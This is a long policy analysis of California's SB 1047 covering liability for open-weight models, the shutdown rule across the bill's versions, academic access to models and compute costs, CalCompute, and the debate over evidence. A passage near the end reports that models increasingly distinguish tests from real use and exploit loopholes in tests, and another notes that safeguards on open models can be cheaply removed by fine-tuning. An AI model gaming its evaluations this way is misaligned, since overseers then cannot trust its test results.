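The company's lawyers could also argue that, because of a gap in the final definition of a derivative, the attacker's copy was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The attorney general could reasonably reply that the company's own release of the original model had materially enabled the harm, and that its protocol still had to address later modifications. The text the California Legislature passed also required courts to interpret the act liberally. Mowshowitz read the bill as leaving cheap fine-tunes with the original developer, and a court would probably have agreed.

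If the company lost, the penalty could reach $12 million, and the damages could be far larger. A license that made users accept all liability would not protect the company, because the bill voided such terms. The power company could also sue under ordinary law.

The outcome would then depend largely on what the company did before release. It would have a strong defense if it had fine-tuned the model itself, as an attacker might, and found that this did not meaningfully help with attacks on power grids. If it had tested only the original model and relied on its refusals, its defense would be weak. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and conceded that a jury could find it careless to release a dangerous model without restrictions.

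On this point, the critics' argument still has force after the amendments. If a model really can help cause a catastrophe, and nobody can prevent its safeguards from being removed, then reasonable care may mean not publishing the weights. Mowshowitz accepted this and thought such a model should stay unpublished until its developer had solved the problem. Mark Lemley, who teaches law and technology at Stanford, was less sure that the bill was worthwhile. In *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, a Stanford Law School interview from September 2024, he said that compliance would still be "a significant burden" for open-source developers even after the changes. He also thought people greatly overstated the risk of rogue AI. But he described the bill as covering all AI projects, such as an AI that writes poetry, when it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

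A company that keeps its weights private has more ways to show that it took care. It can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought detecting misuse this way was far easier than building safety into the model. A company that publishes its weights can't do either for the copies other people run, so a court would look mainly at its decision to publish.

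## The shutdown rule and the supply of open models to universities

Li's op-ed linked SB 1047 to university research through open-weight models, which companies such as Meta paid to train and academics could never have afforded to train themselves. Li and other critics feared that under the bill, students and professors would lose access to new models. A company cannot switch off a copy of its model that a stranger has downloaded, so a law requiring it to do so would rule out publishing the weights. Even without that requirement, a company might stop publishing weights for fear of lawsuits over what strangers did with its model.

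The prediction would hold only if the bill gave companies a strong reason to withhold model weights and academic research depended on models large enough for the bill to cover.

### Who predicted the loss of open models

Li argued that the "kill switch" would make people hesitate to write code and collaborate, for fear that "the programs they download and build on will be deleted". She cited computer science students who study open-weight models, and asked how universities could train the next generation without access to models and data. She thought the bill would "deal a death knell to academic AI".

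*Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces a brief post of July 12 in which LeCun praised an argument of Ng's and said, without explaining how, that SB 1047 "would essentially kill open source AI". Ng's letters that summer were about misuse and vague standards, so LeCun probably had liability in mind. He worked for the company whose open models mattered most to American academics, which gave him unusual knowledge of how it might react and a stake in the outcome.

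In a message added to the September veto letter, Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley told Newsom that the bill would end open-source models, and that AI research, including safety research, could not do without them. Siddhartha Jain, a research scientist at the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote in another message there that people who work on open language models rely on large organizations to train them, and that the bill would make it "far too risky for them to make models open weights". Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked the governor to regulate uses of models and not to scare people out of releasing them.

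In their August statement, as CalChamber reported it, the researchers also predicted fewer open releases and called the bill's carve-outs for open-weight models insufficient. The July 3 text did not exempt open-weight models as such, but its size thresholds excluded every existing model. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had told TIME in June that no existing system would be covered.

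That protection would probably not have lasted long. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model at the time. A successor trained with 2.7 times as much computing power would have passed 10^26, and SB 1047 would have covered it if the computing cost more than $100 million. The researchers were right that the bill would soon have reached new open models. Whether that would have stopped anyone from releasing them depends first on what the shutdown rule required.

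### What a "full shutdown" covered in each version

The complaint about the kill switch was accurate in the spring. The California Legislature's April 8 text defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The bill's definition of a person included any individual or company, so the natural reading covered a graduate student with a downloaded copy. A developer had to be able to carry out a full shutdown before training began, unless it could first rule out dangerous capabilities. No developer that planned to publish its weights could have met that requirement. The wording was still in the bill when the Senate passed it on May 21.

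Wiener amended the shutdown rule on June 5. The California Legislature's text of that date replaced "a person" with the original developer and anyone operating a large computing cluster. It also excluded models received under a license that the owner neither granted at its own discretion nor negotiated separately. Open licenses generally fit this description, since anyone who accepts the standard terms can use the model. According to MultiState, the amendment addressed a concern that only closed models could comply.

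The exclusion was hard to read, as CalChamber complained. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the complaint and then replaced the whole definition of a full shutdown on June 20. Under the new definition, it meant stopping "any of the following": the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer".

According to the committee's analysis, a developer could now build the shutdown ability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of into the model itself. The committee also meant to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control, and it assured the open-source community that the models they downloaded "will not contain an immutable kill switch". But it had applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to "a covered model", and the July 3 text did not change this.

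On August 19 the legislature amended the rule to cover "a covered model controlled by a developer", and the final text kept this wording. An unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the August version explains that once a developer has released a model's weights, it does not control other people's copies, so it has no duty to be able to shut them down.

| Text | What a full shutdown had to stop | A copy on a stranger's computer |
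|---|---|---|
| April 8, unchanged on this point until June 5 | The model, all copies and all derivatives on the computers of "a person" | Included, on the natural reading |
| June 5 | Copies on computers of the developer or a cluster operator, except models under standard open licenses | Excluded |
| June 20 and July 3 | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controls | Unclear, but probably excluded |
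| August 19 and final | Training, and any covered model or derivative the developer controls | Excluded |

### How far Li could read the bill as she did

Li's op-ed appeared on August 6, during the weeks when the wording was unclear. Several things supported her reading. The phrase "a covered model" had no limit attached, while the line below it did. The committee had also deleted the express exclusion for openly licensed models, so anyone comparing the June 5 and July 3 texts could reasonably think that open models had lost their protection. Another clause required courts to interpret the act liberally.

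The better reading of the bill contradicted her. The July text counted an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so a downloaded copy was a derivative outside the developer's control. If "a covered model" already included every such copy, limiting the rule for derivatives would have had no effect on exact copies. The committee had also explained its intention in writing in June, and courts are usually reluctant to read a law as requiring the impossible.

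Brookings reached a similar verdict. It accused critics of misrepresenting several parts of SB 1047 but called Li's claim "more ambiguous" and accepted that the wording could have caused confusion. It also said that earlier versions had unambiguously required the developer to have control of the model, which was true of the June 5 text but not of the April one. The open-source community's alarm made sense in response to the April text.

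Li's fear about deletion is harder to defend. A file of weights on a student's hard drive has no connection to the company that made it, and the bill did not require developers to create one. The closest provision, in the July text, let a court order a developer "to modify, implement a full shutdown, or delete" a covered model and the derivatives under the developer's control. The court could do so only if the model had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or was an imminent threat to public safety. Such an order would bind the developer but would not apply to copies on other people's computers.

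A shutdown could also have reached universities through cloud companies, which the bill required to be able to shut off customers who had bought enough capacity to train a covered model. A research group renting a few processors would have been far below that level. The people most exposed to a shutdown were those who used a model on its developer's own servers, and the developer can cut off their access at any time without any law requiring it.

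If the shutdown rule had covered downloaded copies, companies could not have complied after publishing their weights, so they would not have published them. Nobody would have lost programs they had already built on, which was the danger Li described. Her conclusion about academic research could still follow from this broad reading of the bill, but the reason would be that companies withheld their models.

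Bengio answered Li in *Fortune* on August 15. He welcomed the requirement that developers be able to shut down their models "but only if they are under their control", and said this limit was there so open-source developers could comply. He was right about the purpose, but the limit on "a covered model" came only with the amendments that the Appropriations Committee approved that same day.

### Liability as a reason not to publish weights

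After August 19, the shutdown rule gave companies no reason to withhold their model weights. Gonzalez, Jain and Ganguli wrote to Newsom after that date, so their fears make sense only if they were about liability.

The final text did not treat publishing weights as careless in itself. Because people could strip an open model's safeguards so cheaply, the model would have been judged by what it could do without them. A company could have safely published a very large model that was no real help in building a weapon, but not one that offered real help, however well it refused dangerous requests.

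Companies would have faced many cases in between, where the bill weighed more heavily on open releases than on closed ones. A company that sells access to a model earns revenue that can offset legal risk, but one that gives the weights away earns nothing from them directly, so a smaller risk may be enough to dissuade it from releasing them. Courts would also have compared a developer's safety protocol with those of its peers. Most leading companies in 2024 kept their best models closed, so an open developer could have looked careless by comparison.

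Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, made this point more generally in his message to Newsom on the veto letter's page. He argued that the safest way to avoid liability would be to do what everyone else was doing, which would freeze safety practices where they were. For open models, following others would have meant keeping the weights private.

Wiener's replies did not fully answer this worry. TIME reported in August that he had pointed, in a July interview with Vox, to amendments made in response to the open-source community. According to TIME, the bill as it then stood exempted original developers from the shutdown requirement once a model had left their control, and limited their liability when others modified it significantly. But removing a model's safeguards takes far less computing power than the July text's fine-tuning threshold, so the original developer remained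 responsible for the risk that worried it most.

*What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on the bill's campaign site, promised more directly that a developer could open-source any covered model after testing it and reasonably determining that it lacked "specific, highly hazardous capabilities". The page predates the June 20 amendments, but the promise also fairly summarizes later versions of the bill. The difficulty for a company was being sure of its own tests, since strangers could keep modifying the model for years after its release.

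Bengio defended the prospect that the bill would make some releases harder. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but did not think it always good. His example was an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. Its terms of use forbade this, but the developer could no longer withdraw it. He wrote that compliance would not be "a trivial box-checking exercise" for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He wanted society to decide democratically how much risk was acceptable, not "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident".

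The dispute over the kill switch obscured the real disagreement between Li and Bengio, which was about the open release of models. Bengio thought a company should hesitate before a release it could not reverse, while Li wanted policy to "empower open-source development" and did not discuss models that might be too dangerous to publish.

*SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a post in the newsletter *Accountable AI*, supports Meta's argument that access to weights spreads power and helps safety research. It treats the chilling effect on open models as a serious concern but finds the amended bill's conditions reasonable. Two mistakes make the bill look less strict than it was. The post quotes the June 5 definition of a shutdown as current, although the legislature had dropped it two months earlier. It also suggests that Meta would have had no responsibility for versions of a covered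 Llama 4 run by others, although the bill required developers to guard against the risks of derivatives.

Brookings added that the bill would have made a difference to open releases only where existing negligence law did not already require similar care. But an explicit ban on some releases, enforceable by the attorney general, would still have worried a company's lawyers. Since the bill never took effect, nobody can measure how many releases it would have prevented. Neither the critics nor the supporters who expected a small effect offered an estimate.

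### How much academic research depends on open weights

Researchers want the weights themselves so that they can examine the numbers inside a model as it produces an answer, retrain it to test an idea, or repeat an experiment on exactly the same model a year later. A company that offers access only through its own servers can change or withdraw the model in the meantime. Gonzalez's remark about safety research is relevant here because a scientist who studies how retraining removes a model's safeguards needs a model that can be retrained freely.

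Neither Li nor Gonzalez gave any figures. The best evidence came later, from a study led by researchers at MIT. *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how scientists used foundation models, which are large models that people adapt to many tasks. Earlier work had mostly counted citations or keywords, which cannot distinguish a paper that uses a model from one that only mentions it. The study found that use had grown at a nearly exponential rate, fastest in linguistics, computer science and engineering, and that open-weight models dominated.

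That supports Li's claim that open models are vital to universities, but the study's findings on size weaken the argument that SB 1047 threatened their supply. In 2013 the median foundation model that developers built was 7.7 times larger than the median one that scientists adopted, and by 2024 it was 26 times larger. SB 1047 would have covered only the very largest models, which were far larger than those a typical scientist was using.

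A company worried about SB 1047 could also have kept publishing smaller models. Google was already releasing the weights of its small Gemma models in 2024 while keeping its flagship Gemini models closed. The bill gave companies no reason to withhold models below its thresholds, so the students in Li's example would mostly have had the same kind of model to study.

The critics' argument is stronger when applied to researchers who need the most capable models. Someone testing whether a model can help design a pathogen learns little from one far behind the frontier. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so a company that withholds its largest model may leave outside researchers with less to build on. Trišović and colleagues found that papers using larger models appeared in higher-impact journals and received more citations. They called this evidence suggestive,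 and the pattern may partly reflect funding, since well-funded groups can afford both larger models and better research.

The study also measured what scientists used, but not whether they could have done without it. Open models are free and run on a researcher's own machines. If they had become scarce, some scientists would have switched to paid services, but others could not have, because their work requires changing the weights or because they lack the money. The study does not separate these groups, so it does not show how much damage a shortage of large open models would have done.

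### The supply of open weights since the veto

Meta was the main American supplier of strong open models when the critics were writing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (2024) that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones.

Meta has since become less open, although SB 1047 never became law. In April 2025 it published the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, but not those of the largest, Behemoth, which was still in training. That July its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first of a new line of models, without publishing its weights.

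Chinese developers took over much of the supply. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) examined the full download history of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, from June 2020 to August 2025, covering 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. The share of Google, Meta and OpenAI fell sharply, while independent developers and, in 2025, Chinese companies gained. Downloads are a rough measure because automated systems fetch the same model many times, and the figures do not show university downloads separately.

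The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated the gap from benchmark scores published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By this measure, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka's method differs from Epoch's, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but together they suggest that the gap has narrowed.

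If these estimates are right, university researchers have open models closer to the frontier than they did when Li wrote, though the strongest come from China. Meta pulled back from open releases even though SB 1047 had been vetoed and no California law prevented them. A company may withhold its best models for commercial reasons, so it is hard to say how much difference the bill's liability rules would have made.

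Where open models come from also matters to the critics' argument. According to TIME, SB 1047 would have applied to every company operating in California. The state could have done little to enforce it against a Chinese developer that only posted its weights online, while Amazon and Meta could not have avoided it. Researchers would probably still have been able to download the leading Chinese models, and any chilling effect would have fallen mainly on American releases.

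## Computing power, the cost threshold and public-sector research

Universities mostly work with models that companies release, but some academics want public money to let universities train frontier models of their own. Li thought SB 1047 would hinder this. She conceded that academic models fell below the bill's threshold in 2024, but wrote that "if we were to rebalance investment in private and public sector AI," academia would come under the bill too. Governments would then be paying universities to build large models while burdening them with rules written for companies.

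Li wrote as if a model needed only to pass the computing threshold "or cost $100 million to train", but under the July text it had to meet both conditions. The difference matters to universities because computing gets cheaper. If 10^26 operations one day cost $14 million, Li's wording would cover a university that spent that much, but the bill would not.

Versions of the bill before June 5 posed a greater risk to academics because they had no cost test and also covered models that performed about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations. As training methods improved, a university lab might have matched that performance on a much smaller budget. The bill would then have applied to the lab even without new public investment, unless the lab could rule out dangerous capabilities. That risk was gone by August, so Li was right to make her prediction depend on investment.

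In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus complained that Li had not made clear how much of the bill applied only above a training threshold. That was a little unfair, because she did say that academic models fell below it. But she said so only after her "death knell" warning, so a reader could easily have thought the danger was immediate.

### What 10^26 operations would cost a university

In 2024 the standard chip for training large models was Nvidia's H100. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. A university with 1,000 H100s running day and night would need almost eight years.

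The assumed speed is well below the chip's theoretical maximum of about 10^15 operations a second, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. The assumption seems reasonable given Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8 × 10^25 operations and roughly 31 million H100-hours, or about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip.

The price of computing is less certain. At $1 an hour, 10^26 operations would cost only $69 million, too little to meet the cost test. The bill required developers to use the average market price of cloud computing, but eight industry and policy groups doubted that anyone could work that out. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), the same August letter that NetChoice signed, notes that cloud customers usually negotiate their own prices and discounts. That could have been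 a real problem for a company spending close to $100 million, but it makes no difference to a university spending far less.

Real university clusters are smaller than the one in this example. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief that Li co-wrote, gives H100 counts for several universities that had just made large purchases and describes them as among the best-equipped in the world. The times below assume that every chip works continuously on one model.

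| Owner | H100 chips | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 300 | 26 years |
| Harvard | 384 | 21 years |
| University of Texas at Austin | 600 | 13 years |
| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | over 10,000 | about 9 months |
| xAI | 100,000 | 29 days |

The chips would be obsolete long before any of the three American universities finished. Researchers there also have to share the chips. According to Klyman and colleagues, an academic with any access to such chips typically has one to eight. A full year on the whole Texas cluster would be worth about $10.5 million at $2 per chip per hour, roughly a tenth of what the cost test required.

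A university that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would not have come under the bill much sooner. To count as a developer, it would have had to use 3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $42 million on the same assumptions and take the Texas cluster four years.

### The gap that public money would have to close

Li's colleagues at Stanford argued for public investment before she wrote about the bill. Daniel Ho, a law professor and senior fellow at the institute Li codirects, testified at a state senate hearing on AI in February 2024, the month Wiener introduced SB 1047. According to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law’s Dan Ho Testifies Before the California State Senate*, he told senators that AI research now needed so much capital that only a handful of private companies were at the frontier. He thought this hurt science and accountability as well as innovation.

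Ho also warned that government lacked the expertise to regulate AI, since fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into public service. Neither point is an argument against regulating large models. If anything, a government short of experts would need well-equipped universities to help it check companies' claims about their own models.

Klyman and colleagues made the same case with more figures. Until 2014, universities produced more notable machine-learning models each year than companies did, but in 2023 companies produced 51 and universities 15. In 2017, Google spent less than $1,000 training its first transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. In 2023, it spent nearly $200 million on computing for Gemini Ultra. The week Princeton announced its 300 H100s, Meta announced that it would buy 350,000.

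AI researchers have moved toward industry, where there is more money. In 2011 new AI PhDs were as likely to go into academia as into industry, but by 2020 almost 70 percent went into industry. According to the brief, American computer science professors earn an average of $113,000 a year, while research scientists at a company such as Meta earn an average of $335,000.

The brief compares the more than $340 billion that the AI industry invested in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that US government agencies gave to academic AI research, a ratio of more than 225 to 1. This overstates the gap because it sets worldwide private investment against one government's spending on universities. Even so, the public sum is small relative to training costs, since one $139 million training run would have used about 9 percent of it.

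A university project could still cross the threshold with public spending well below private spending. The National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body, proposed spending $32 billion a year on non-defense AI. Klyman and colleagues note that this is less than a tenth of what industry invests, but would pay for some 230 training runs at $139 million each. The Swiss center's publicly funded computer is already large enough to cross the threshold, if its owners give most of a year to a single model. Li's scenario was therefore more plausible than the budgets of individual universities suggest.

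The United States had nothing comparable set aside for academics. Its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a federal pilot program in 2024, gives researchers time on computers owned by government agencies and companies. The pilot's capacity was equal to about 5,000 H100s, which together would take about 19 months to perform 10^26 operations. In practice, that capacity is spread across many separate machines that serve many projects.

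California's public colleges were still planning on a much smaller scale in late 2026. KQED's *Why California's Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the community college system, the largest higher education system in the country, was asking the state for $21 million to build a more independent AI network. The University of California was considering something similar, although it had just signed another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT. Spending the whole $21 million on H100 time at $2 an hour would buy about 15 percent of 10^26 operations. The colleges mainly wanted a cheaper alternative to commercial chatbots, so they were not planning to train a frontier model.

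Li and her co-authors blamed the universities' position on money, chips, salaries and the slow way universities organize research, and did not list safety regulation among the causes. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 by December 2024, so they had less reason to mention it, but the problems they described existed before the bill and continued after it.

### Fines and compliance costs

Other critics thought SB 1047 would directly strain university budgets. William Wang, who holds a chair in AI at UC Santa Barbara, signed the September veto letter. In a message published with the *Open Letter*, he told Newsom that the bill would harm teaching and research at UC campuses "by diverting resources away from core academic programs".

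Wang did not explain how this would happen. The bill put safety duties on a campus only if it trained a covered model or operated a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s even at their theoretical maximum speed. UC's main role in the bill was as the preferred host of CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. UC might have ended up paying part of the cluster's running costs, which is the most charitable reading of Wang's worry.

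Andrew Bempong, a Stanford master's student in computer science, warned in a Stanford Daily opinion piece, *SB 1047 and the enduring tech-policy divide* (2025), that fines of $50,000 to $10 million could take up a large part of a research university's funding. He thought Stanford researchers might decide it was safest to release nothing. The piece appeared more than seven months after the veto.

Bempong took those amounts from the wrong part of the bill. The California Legislature set them for operators of large computing clusters and for auditors who broke the rules. A university lab could have faced them for lying in an audit of a company, but not for building its own models. For developers, the maximum penalty was a share of the computing cost. On a $139 million model, it would have been $13.9 million for a first violation and $41.7 million for a later one. His figures were therefore too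 low for a university that trained a covered model and irrelevant to one that didn't. He also described the Frontier Model Division as part of the bill, although the legislature had removed it in August 2024.

Ordinary compliance would have been a more realistic burden than fines. A university that trained a covered model would have needed a safety protocol, an annual outside audit, and a senior officer willing to sign the compliance statement. A company can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over many commercial products, but a group of universities with a single research model could not, and its grants might not cover such expenses. Neither Li nor Wang estimated the cost. It would probably have been small next to the cost of the computing, but universities would have had much less room for it in their budgets than Google.

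### CalCompute

SB 1047 also contained a plan, called CalCompute, for the kind of public investment Li was asking for. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature declared that the state had an essential role in making computing power accessible to academic researchers and startups as well as large companies.

The February text would have required California's Department of Technology to hire consultants "to create" a public cloud computing cluster, mainly for research into the safe use of large models. Under the final text, a 14-member consortium would instead write only "a framework for the creation of" the cluster, named CalCompute, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2026. The report would cover California's existing computing power, CalCompute's cost, possible funding sources and how to choose its users. The consortium would also have to make reasonable efforts to place the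 cluster within the University of California.

The industry and policy groups behind the August letter complained that CalCompute had been "reduced to a mere feasibility study" and might never be built. They were right about the wording, but the earlier version had promised little more. It too would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it in a budget. Neither version specified a budget or a number of chips, so the state could have passed SB 1047 without building CalCompute.

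Li did not mention CalCompute in her op-ed, even though she called for "doubling down on public-sector AI investment". The September veto letter and Wang's message don't mention it either. The reasons for these omissions are unclear. Li may reasonably have thought that an unfunded plan was not worth discussing, but she told readers that the bill would cripple public-sector research without telling them that it also proposed a computer for public-sector researchers. The complaint that CalCompute was too weak came from industry groups, which needed it less than the professors did.

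After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener included CalCompute in his next AI bill, SB 53. In early 2025 that bill contained little more than CalCompute and whistleblower protections, according to AGORA's copy of the text, *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025). Newsom signed the final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

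The CalCompute section of the new law is nearly the same as the old one. The California Legislature moved the deadline to January 1, 2027, and set the makeup of the consortium: four members from universities and national laboratories, three from labor organizations, three from groups such as consumer advocates, and four technical experts. Members would be unpaid, and the consortium would dissolve after delivering its report. The section still takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

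StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026) reports that CalCompute was left out of the state budget in the May 2026 review. The Government Operations Agency had been expected to assemble the consortium, but a community group already working with the agency formed one itself, with the agency's approval. Its members include researchers from seven California universities, some of them from the Stanford institute that Li codirects. In early December 2026 the group was still preparing its report for the January 1 deadline.

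CalCompute is far from being a computer, as the group's finances show. The group, a nonprofit that also calls itself CalCompute, asked donors on a crowdfunding site for about $13,700 to help produce the report. Of this, $3,700 was for language models to help with research and writing, and $10,000 was for renting computing power, enough to run one H100 chip for about seven months at $2 an hour.

In a report of November 16, 2026, the Government Operations Agency recommended that the state own and operate CalCompute and fund it with a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay independent organizations to check their models. Researchers could then use CalCompute to test advanced AI systems and their safety measures. Daniel Romo, who directs the consortium, supports this but told StateScoop that safety testing was only a small part of what communities needed.

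Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so a cluster for testing companies' models would do a lot for academic safety research while keeping universities far below SB 1047's threshold. Even if Li had got a large public investment in computing, it would have led to covered models only if the people in charge had chosen to spend most of the money on a few very large training runs.

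### A publicly funded frontier model under SB 1047

Klyman and colleagues wanted a new generation of government-backed institutions to create "a public option for safe and trustworthy AI". If one had been set up, it might well have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

The bill would have applied only if whoever trained the model was a "person". Both the February and final texts defined a person with a list of individuals, companies and associations that ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". The word "other" implies that everything on the list is nongovernmental, so a state agency would have fallen outside the bill. The University of California could have argued that it did too, but the list includes corporations, and UC's governing board is legally a corporation. Stanford, Caltech and the University of Southern California are private, so they could not have made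 that argument. Li's prediction therefore fits Stanford, her own university, better than it fits the public sector.

The bill valued computing at average cloud prices, whatever the developer had paid, so a private university could not have stayed under the cost threshold by using discounted computing or free time on a government supercomputer.

The bill also had no exemption for research, and it required the risk assessment before almost any internal use. A chemistry department that wanted to try its university's new model on a drug design problem would have had to wait for the assessment, even if nobody outside the campus could use the model. This delay would have harmed science, and it is a better example of what Li feared than the fines are.

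Wiener could have set a higher dollar threshold for nonprofit research, or let universities use a covered model internally before completing the assessment. The final text already allowed the Government Operations Agency to raise the computing threshold starting in 2027, after hearing from academics and others. A nine-member board would approve such changes, with two seats reserved for academic AI experts. But raising the threshold for everyone would also have released companies from the bill, so an exemption would have suited universities better.

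A complete exemption for universities would have been harder to defend than a limited one. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon is equally dangerous whether a company or a university trained it, and a company could have avoided the rules by paying a university to do its training. A limited exemption, which Li didn't ask for in her op-ed, would have met her objection without weakening the duties on companies. Wiener would have given up little by adding it in 2024, when no university could have used it.

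## Whether the evidence justified regulating in 2024

Some critics thought California had no good reason to regulate large models yet, so exempting universities would not have satisfied them. They gave three reasons, often without distinguishing them. LeCun and Ng said that the catastrophes the bill was meant to prevent were speculative. Researchers who signed an August statement said that nobody could measure dangerous capabilities well enough to base a law on the results. Li said that the bill left out harms AI was already causing, such as bias and deepfakes.

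Each claim could be right without the others. The claims about speculation and measurement are in tension, because if tests are too crude to find a dangerous capability, failing to find one does not show that a model is safe.

### Speculative risks, crude tests and present harms

After the veto, Ng wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that regulation should rest on "science, not science-fiction". He credited Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute with observing that the term "AI safety" had come to mean a broad set of speculative risks. The August signatories, quoted by Context Fund, said the bill tried to solve "questionably real problems using scientifically unfounded methods".

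Supporters agreed that the danger lay in the future. The California Assembly's privacy committee wrote in June that the bill concerned models so advanced "that they are not yet known to exist". The dispute was therefore about whether a legislature may act on a forecast, and how good the forecast has to be. According to *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, the answer depends on how dangerous large models are. Dan Hendrycks, who headed the bill's main sponsor, put the chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk at 80 percent. Anyone who believed that would want strict rules, but the bill looked like "overkill" to anyone who didn't.

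The evidence needed to justify a law depends on what the law requires, and SB 1047 would have required developers to do several very different things. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 2 percent might oppose a ban on releasing models but still want companies to test them and publish the results.

The objection about measurement has held up best of the three. CalChamber quotes the August researchers on the "unscientific nature of AI risk forecasting and 'capability' assessment". That month, House Science Committee Democrats told the speaker of the California Assembly that standards, benchmarks and evaluations for AI safety were "significantly underdeveloped". Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, added that SB 1047 would hold companies to federal guidance that did not exist yet.

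These complaints mattered because the bill made a model's release depend on the developer's own risk assessment, which a jury might later have judged. The bill prescribed no particular benchmark, so companies could have complied despite the immature science, but they and later juries would have had to guess how much testing was enough.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research survey by more than 100 experts, with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. They use the term "evaluation gap" to mean that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Testing had also become harder over the previous year because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in the tests. The researchers worried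 that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Unreliable tests are a reason not to base a ban on their results, but they do not show that a model is safe.

Li was right that the bill did not cover present harms such as biased hiring tools and deepfakes, which would not have counted as critical harms. But she also wrote that the bill failed to address "the very real issues it was authored to solve", and bias was never one of those issues. Most state AI laws of the period already dealt with harmful outputs, as Kohler noted. SB 1047 did not stop legislators from passing more of them.

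She could reasonably have argued instead that legislators were spending their limited time on the wrong problem, but she did not name any measure on bias or deepfakes that SB 1047 had displaced.

A legislature that waited for overwhelming proof might have neglected the harms Li cared about as well as the ones Wiener did. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), computer scientists at MIT and the Montreal institute Mila, quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser to a Stanford center on geopolitics. Helberg opposed action on AI discrimination because "there really hasn't been massive evidence" of it. Casper and colleagues point out that some bias is hard to detect. A model trained not to say hostile things about a group will still describe different groups in subtly different ways.

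### How the evidence argument developed

Li, Stoica, Narayanan and 14 other researchers made the case more carefully in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), published on September 24, 2024, five days before the veto. They cited the fight over SB 1047 as a sign that researchers disagreed about which risks to put first, whether or when those risks would materialize, and who should deal with them. They wrote that if lawmakers wanted "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard", because major legislation might otherwise do more harm than good.

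They did not say how high the standard should be or whether SB 1047 counted as highly committal, and they took no position on the veto. A supporter of the bill could have accepted their rule and replied that publishing a safety plan does not commit anyone to very much.

The proposal's signatories were also less dismissive of the risks than Ng or LeCun. They thought "significantly more powerful and risky AI models" would probably appear soon, and they wanted an early-warning system to give society more time to prepare. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and people would report misuse afterwards. The signatories did not specify who should receive the warnings.

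The academic critics relied mainly on the concept of "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. SB 1047 already contained a version of this idea, first in its "hazardous capability" test and later in its "materially enabled" wording. But in 2024 there was little agreement on how large any model's marginal risk was.

Li had called the bill's thresholds arbitrary, and Bommasani and colleagues wrote that there was "no solid evidence" behind the computing thresholds in Biden's executive order and the EU's AI Act. SB 1047 used the same 10^26 figure as the order. Casper and colleagues agreed that computing power and cost can be poor proxies for danger, but thought they might be the only workable ones until governments could evaluate models well. They argued that a badly placed threshold creates some unnecessary paperwork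 for a few companies if a law only makes developers register their models, but would do far more damage if it triggered a ban on release.

Bommasani and colleagues also wanted a "blueprint" that matched possible developments to policy responses. People who disagreed about how likely a development was might still agree on what to do if it happened. For instance, an entry might require a developer to keep a model's weights private if the model helps novices complete laboratory steps they could not complete with a search engine. SB 1047 worked roughly this way, except that it left each developer to decide what counted as an unreasonable risk.

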